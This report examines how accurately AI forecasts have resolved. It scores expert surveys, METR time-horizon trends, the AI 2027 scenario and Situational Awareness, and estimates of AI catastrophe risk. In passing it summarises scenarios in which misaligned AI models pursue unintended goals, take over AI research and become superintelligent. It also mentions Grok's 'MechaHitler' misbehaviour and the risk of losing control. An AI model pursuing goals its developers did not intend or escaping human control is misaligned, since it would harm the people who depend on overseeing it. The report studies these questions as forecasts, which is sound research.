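Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33 per cent or more, over twice the forecast.

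The result is less dramatic as a count of problems because the set had only 15, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two. When the experts answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model to five. Five successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, and scores on later sets may be lower.

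In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeds the public's median. In November, Naam read the same model's horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours, which would exceed all three medians. The final result may also depend on whether the tasks METR added in November count.

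The experts' median for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's original trend. But their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, which implies each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half to three years. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon by 2028.

Checking such forecasts before the deadline makes underestimates look more common than they are. If a forecast predicts the best score by December, a higher score in any earlier month shows that it was too low, but no one can tell that it was too high until December ends. A tally in July would therefore make even unbiased forecasters appear to have underestimated progress.

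### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so their answers test whether people who expect rapid progress overestimate what will happen within a year. The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

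| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
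| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, 77 per cent of the respondents' intervals contained the result, close to the stated 80 per cent. Individual COVID-19 scenario models did far worse. But the 77 per cent figure is based on only seven outcomes, and fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 per cent after publication, and the 77 per cent figure may predate that change.

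The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25 per cent, when the previous best had been 2 per cent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 per cent too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 per cent too high. The median of all the forecasts combined was almost equal to the result.

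Respondents did worse on effects outside benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, and their forecast of public concern was about three times too high. They underestimated revenue partly because the starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result.

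The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models' capabilities were. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so the forecasts of that rating cannot be scored.

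Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust.

Some of the same questions also appeared on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Its page for the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows only three to five forecasters for each question, which is far too few to judge how accurate the platform is on AI. Five people forecast FrontierMath, and their combined forecast was 14 per cent.

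### METR's trend as a forecast

One can score METR's seven-month doubling time as if it were a forecast, although the 2025 paper noted that growth might recently have sped up. OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes, in April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten months later. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours by then, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about 10. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

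METR's confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the slower forecast was only just compatible with it. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence about the model's upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding few months might be a statistical artefact.

The evidence for acceleration looks stronger over a longer period. On Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled roughly every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be just under five months.

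In January, METR (2026) used more tasks to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the trend by only one or two months.

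In *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January estimates, the author calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The author predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, reasoning that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That doesn't settle the prediction, because growth can slow and still be exponential.

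The trend may also be accurate for METR's tasks but overstate what models can do in ordinary work. In the November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam used company data to estimate the length of internal tasks that models complete with 80 per cent success. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for flawed tasks and tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 to 41 times as long.

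Part of that gap may arise because METR measures how long a generally skilled professional takes, while a specialist may be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated horizons three to four times too long.

### Overestimates of AI's usefulness

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI, so readers can't simply adjust every forecast upwards. The best-known example is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

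After finishing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Forecasters who rely on such impressions can therefore be wrong about the present as well as the future. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, later acknowledged that before the trial's results were available, it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

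The slowdown may not have lasted. METR ran a second round with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. Some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed work on which the tools helped most. METR thought AI probably helped programmers more than it had in early 2025, but regarded the new data as weak evidence of how much more.

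More recently, some forecasters seem to have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a November study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures and METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration. If just over half of the extra growth came from AI, AI alone would have sped up growth by a factor of about 1.45, more than Greenblatt expected.

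That comparison is rough because a faster-rising index does not necessarily mean faster research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but given the 2025 trial's results, such reports are poor evidence of how large the effect is.

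Some public predictions of benchmark scores have also been too high. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades claims by many people, includes a forecast of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2 per cent. The Epoch AI analyst had also expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50 per cent. These examples can't show how common overestimates are, because bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones.

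Whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend on both the forecaster and the question. Participants in general contests and panels mostly underestimated benchmark scores, while enthusiasts came closer and sometimes overestimated them. Forecasts of effects outside benchmarks showed no similar pattern, since forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern and the benefit to programmers.

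### Predictions that laboratories made before training

AI companies can sometimes predict a model's performance before they train it. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI described predictions that it had registered internally before training finished. One concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved the problems, then fitted the relation

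−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where C is the computing power used for training, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. The mean is over problems of similar difficulty. As C grows, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100 per cent. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's performance were accurate for most groups of problems, though the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. The company acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

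OpenAI had an advantage over outside forecasters because it decided how much computing power to use. In epidemic modeling terms, it made a scenario projection and controlled that driver itself. Anyone forecasting the industry's best score must also predict how much companies will spend, which methods they will find and when they will release their models. OpenAI also knew the results when it chose which predictions to report, so outsiders can't tell whether it left out any failures.

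### Who grades the forecasts

The institute graded other people's forecasts, using questions written years earlier. Forecasters can also grade themselves credibly if they can't change their answers or decide the outcomes. Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, recorded her answers to the 2025 survey on 13 December 2024, and the organisers determined the results. She ranked third among the 421 respondents. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, an assessment that is easy to check against the published results.

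The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the following year and later marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. For 2025, it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and marked this as a miss when investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Other predictions left more room for judgement. The report marked as a hit its prediction that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make a "meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position, but it named no market share that would have counted as one.

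Without probabilities, a reader also can't tell a bold prediction from a safe one. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page lists only successful predictions.

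## How have long AI scenarios such as AI 2027 turned out?

*AI 2027*, the best-known long AI scenario, was broadly right about the direction of AI progress in 2025 but predicted faster progress than occurred on several of the quantities its authors could measure. Nobody can yet score its central claim, that AI systems will take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by about the end of that year. The scenario's own authors have done most of the grading so far.

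### What AI 2027 contains

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The main text is a story with dated events about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarises the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself, pass human level around mid-year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The US government builds closer ties with the AI companies, and China steals the leading American model. The story later splits into two endings.

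Appendices support the story with numerical forecasts, such as when AI will match the best human programmers. The story itself has no overall probability and is closer to what this report calls a scenario projection.

The authors have said that events in the story happen sooner than their median forecasts, but close to the date most of them considered most likely. The two dates differ because a forecaster who allows for very long delays will have a median later than the most likely date. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028, and his own median was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the appendix on timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

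Specific details were even less likely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that AIs develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He said goals are so hard to predict that any specific answer would be unlikely.

### How the authors graded 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared 15 numerical predictions with the position at the end of 2025. For each they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as the scenario. In essence, the ratio is

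pace = (time the scenario took to reach a level) / (time it really took),

counting from publication. OpenAI's valuation gives a simple example. The company was worth $300 billion in April 2025 and $500 billion in October, six months later. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after two months, so the pace is 2/6, or 0.33. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

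The ratio of actual to predicted pace can depend heavily on when it is calculated. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 per cent. If the predicted rise is treated as a straight line ending at the end of August, actual progress was about 0.2 times the predicted pace. By the end of December the best score was 80.9 per cent, and the same calculation gives about 0.4.

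Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, so that computing power counted only once. This gave 58 to 66 per cent, which they reported as roughly 65 per cent. They chose this method because they are most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and other measures track that directly. To their credit, they reported a lower figure than equal weighting gives, but the same data can produce figures from 58 to 84 per cent, depending on the method.

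They then used the pace to reschedule the rest of the story:

new date = 2025.25 + (old date − 2025.25) / pace.

In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would take 2.7 years, until late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed these dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

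In some cases, it was unclear what AI 2027 had predicted. METR's 80 per cent time horizon for coding had grown 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 model. But the graph shared at the time contained an error, and the time horizon had grown only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph.

A similar problem affected *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up work. METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers were slower with AI, led the authors to lower their estimate of uplift for the start of that year. They believed uplift had risen during 2025, but their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the beginning, so measured from the old estimate it had hardly moved. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project called the resulting grade arguably "unfairly harsh". One of the authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift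 scored only 17 per cent mainly because they had revised their estimate of its level, and less because of how fast it grew.

### Why the result rose to 70–90 per cent

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their post, putting the pace at about 75 per cent based on a preliminary analysis of more data. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

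Part of the rise reflects real events, such as revenue moving further ahead of the scenario since the first grading. But the authors had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. Dropping SWE-bench, one of the worst results, by itself raises the average, though dropping computing predictions that were mostly on schedule probably lowers it.

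Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating how fast AI is progressing now. But the old misses still count when judging how accurate the scenario was, and the February and August figures aren't comparable for that purpose. An evaluator would have to score the same list on both dates to find out how much the scenario had caught up.

The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors used. They still thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. Perhaps they should have, but switching now would mean counting a failed forecast as correct after seeing the result.

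### Predictions without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims for 2025 to be on schedule. The first four judgements below come from their February post and the others from the August update.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Authors' judgement |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct |
| Mid-2025: coding agents make substantial changes on their own, taking instructions through Slack or Teams | Fairly accurate, but little use of Slack or Teams |
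| Late 2025: the leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Too large; the best US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| Late 2025: models in public use no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023–24 | Unclear, because of the "MechaHitler" incident with xAI's Grok |
| Early 2026: AI automates coding | Very accurate |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects and gives priority to computing power | Apparently wrong |
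| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about six months behind | About right; one estimate is seven months |
| Mid-2026: the leading company can keep out major criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Probably wrong for Anthropic and OpenAI |

Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. AI 2027 describes companies training models to follow a written specification of their behaviour, which they were already doing when it was published, as the authors acknowledge. Other claims are too vague to grade. The story calls late-2025 models "frequently updated", and one reader would have given this a B or B-minus because the authors never specified how often. The same reader noticed that companies now release their best models within about a month, while the story seemed to have them working in secret for much longer. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

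Claims about whether models are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended, are even harder to grade. The greatest danger in AI 2027 comes from misaligned models. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that benchmarks and revenue can be graded rigorously, but nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

Outside reviews have been favourable but narrow. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario after about five months. That is roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace, higher than the authors' own figure, though the post warned that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. A year after the scenario was published, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) found that it had correctly predicted agents' uneven success. They were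 strong at research and coding but had made less headway with consumers.

### What a pace ratio misses

The authors wrote the predictions, chose the measures, estimated several of the outcomes and decided how to average them. They have published a spreadsheet of their estimates and reported most of their awkward results, so there is little reason to suspect bad faith. But for uplift, both the prediction and the outcome are their own estimates, which is weaker evidence than an exam score that someone else recorded.

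A single pace is also meaningful only if events happen in roughly the predicted order. By mid-2026, coding automation had arrived on time but the consolidation of Chinese AI had not happened. Slowing down the whole scenario would not produce that sequence. If China never merges its AI projects, the pace for that claim falls towards zero as the years pass, and the average stops measuring delay. The order matters because the later parts of the scenario depend on an arms race between the US and China.

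The predictions for 2025 mostly continued trends already visible, such as rising revenue and better coding agents. Someone who expected those trends to continue, but no intelligence explosion in 2027, could have made many of the same predictions. Nobody has compared *AI 2027* with such a baseline, as epidemiologists routinely do with their forecasts, so we can't tell from a pace of 0.65 or 0.9 whether the scenario predicted better than simple extrapolation. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be very confident about whether the explosion would begin in 2027.

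### The timeline models and their critics

The appendix on timelines has drawn the most detailed criticism. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, went through the model's code and assumptions. Much of the argument concerns *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 per cent less. The total time for all future doublings is then

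T(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T.

If T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. Assuming such a curve largely determines the forecast, however capable AI is now, so the curve needs strong evidence. titotal thought it lacked that evidence and that most of the objections still applied to an updated model that Lifland released in June 2025.

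The AI 2027 authors replied that their model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticise their reasoning. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, also defends using imperfect models, although its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

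AI Futures Project later moved somewhat closer to its critics' views. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland wrote in August 2026 that he was glad he had trusted his own forecast, which was later than the old model's.

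Their dates then moved earlier again. The table gives the authors' medians. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" would be worth more to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
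| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An intermediate update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had already moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The November change followed METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. If METR is right, that forecast was badly wrong, with a Brier score of at least 0.92. The error involves the same assumption they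 had revised in December, so they seem to have overcorrected.

In August the authors were somewhat more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. But they had chosen the inputs to all three themselves, partly by intuition, and acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would have been.

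The November evidence is uncertain too. METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI. At the low end, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.24. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), who takes these risks seriously, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

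### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 blog post that described AI year by year. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, although it predates ChatGPT. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he lists specific errors. The post predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear.

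By the pace ratio, the first two events happened more than twice as fast as in the story, and the third has a pace near zero. Averaging the three paces would give a respectable number but hide that all three predictions were wrong. There is also selection bias, because people remember this post for holding up and no one has counted the similar posts from 2021 that did not. A fair test of Kokotajlo's method is therefore how well his later predictions do, starting with *AI 2027*.

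Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post, grades it claim by claim. Aschenbrenner expected American companies' secret algorithms to give them a lasting lead over open models. The scorecard marks this wrong because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind and much cheaper. It also finds that AI revenue was meaningfully below the figure he sketched, about $100 billion a year.

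His best-known claims were still undecided after two years. He predicted that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government would start a formal project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The scorecard lists both as open and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as pending. Readers could check parts of the argument about competition and money, but hardly anything about its conclusion.

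### Scoring a story claim by claim

A detailed scenario seldom happens in full, even when each step is likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is only 11 per cent. The author should expect eight to happen, and there is a 32 per cent chance of seven or fewer, so two or three misses don't count against the forecast. Five or fewer hits would, because the chance of that is only 3 per cent. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the full scenario is more likely, but so is a large number of misses.

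Marking a whole scenario true or false will nearly always give "false", and it won't show which claims were right. An evaluator learns more by listing the claims before their deadlines and scoring each one separately. However, *AI 2027* gives no probabilities for most of the events in its story, so an evaluator can only mark those events as hits or misses.

Scoring a model's assumptions separately can also show which of them was wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated when companies could afford to train transformative AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the *AI 2027* grades, a reader quoted a retrospective by Alexander, who found Cotra's projections of spending and computing prices roughly right. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and Alexander put the real figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to factors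 of 3.7 and 243, a gap large enough to throw off the overall estimate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's later forecasts are easier to score than the AI 2027 story because they include ranges. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval for the arrival of the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The interval score, where lower is better, adds the interval's width in years to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Kokotajlo's interval is 3.25 years wide and Lifland's about 43, so Kokotajlo scores better unless the automated coder arrives after about April 2034, when his penalty would exceed the difference in width. To decide when it has arrived, an evaluator would still need a rule for when a company "would rather" dismiss its engineers.

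The November authors also gave probabilities of 35 to 65 per cent that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, their Brier scores will range from 0.12 to 0.42. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, warned that some people will treat a quiet 2027 as discrediting everyone who thought an explosion possible. He argued that such forecasters should lose some credibility but not all of it, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's median is too early half the time. That defence is sound for one forecast, but it becomes less convincing each time another of the forecaster's medians passes without the event.

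Since August, the authors have stated that their forecast dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that this had been unclear before and that their documentation had implied the opposite. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, evaluators will not be able to score the dates directly, because they will first have to decide how much of any delay the slowdown caused.

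## Can forecasts of AI harm and catastrophe be scored?

Evaluators can score forecasts of AI harm if the harm is measurable and happens often enough. Probabilities of catastrophe are hard to score because even decades without a catastrophe barely distinguish a low estimate from a high one. Researchers have proposed scoring other forecasts instead, such as those of early warning signs. In one test relevant to biological risk, AI models helped novices in the laboratory much less than forecasters expected.

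### Capability, use and harm

A prediction that AI will cause harm usually combines three claims: a model becomes able to do something dangerous (capability), someone uses that ability (use), and damage follows (harm). For example, answering virology questions better than virologists is a capability. Use depends on whether an untrained person can turn the answers into laboratory work and whether anyone tries, and the harm would be an epidemic.

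If harm can come about only in this way, its probability is

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(use | capability) × P(harm | use).

Suppose two forecasters both give the capability a 90 per cent chance. One gives a 10 per cent chance that it will be used and a 5 per cent chance that its use will cause harm, so the overall risk is 0.45 per cent. The other gives 50 per cent for each, so the overall risk is 22.5 per cent. If a model passes the relevant test, both forecasters get the same good score for capability, but their estimates of the overall risk still differ by a factor of 50.

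Forecasters' record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how accurately they forecast harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that anyone who claims AI raises biological risk needs a theory of how it would do so and a sound way to test that theory. It found the existing studies were at an early stage, and often speculative or limited in their methods.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how the capabilities of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, would affect the risk of harm. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if LLMs reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

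Evaluators can check whether a model has matched the virologists, but they can't easily check the fivefold rise in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked about the risk in 2028. If that year passes without such an epidemic, the result will barely favour an estimate of 0.3 per cent over one of 1.5 per cent, because it is only 1.01 times as likely under the lower estimate.

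### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 per cent, on the first view and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, on the second. Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. The number of quiet years needed to favour it by a factor of K is

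n = ln K / ln(0.999/0.99),

which is about 254 years for a factor of ten.

The disagreement matters for policy because, if the risk stays constant, the lower estimate implies a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century and the higher one 63 per cent.

A catastrophe in any year would immediately favour the higher estimate by a factor of ten, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

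Harms that can occur in many places are easier to score. If the same two forecasters were predicting a serious AI accident at each of 100 companies, and the accidents were independent, two and a half years without an accident would favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten. Accidents at companies that use the same model would not be independent, so reaching that factor would take longer.

People can score forecasts of human extinction only if humanity survives, so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability will always get the best score. A forecaster who cared only about their score would give a probability of zero, however great the danger.

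### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such forecasting as an academic exercise, but hold that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom. They also argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

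A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI too unlike any past event for this method to work. They see no evidence in events such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, although nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause extinction. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Small and large AI accidents have no comparable relationship.

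That leaves personal judgement, and personal estimates vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

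Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, the usual reason for trusting a forecaster's judgement, can't reveal exaggerated estimates of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except when the true probability is below 1 per cent, in which case they say 1 per cent. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

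These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters in this example differ only on events with a true chance below 1 per cent. Such events make up one question in a hundred, and luck on the other questions hides the difference. If both answered the same questions and the evaluator scored only those on which they disagreed, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with either score. An evaluator could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks in a field with many rare events, such as company bankruptcies. But nobody could write a thousand independent questions about AI catastrophe, and skill at predicting bankruptcies might not carry over to predicting catastrophe.

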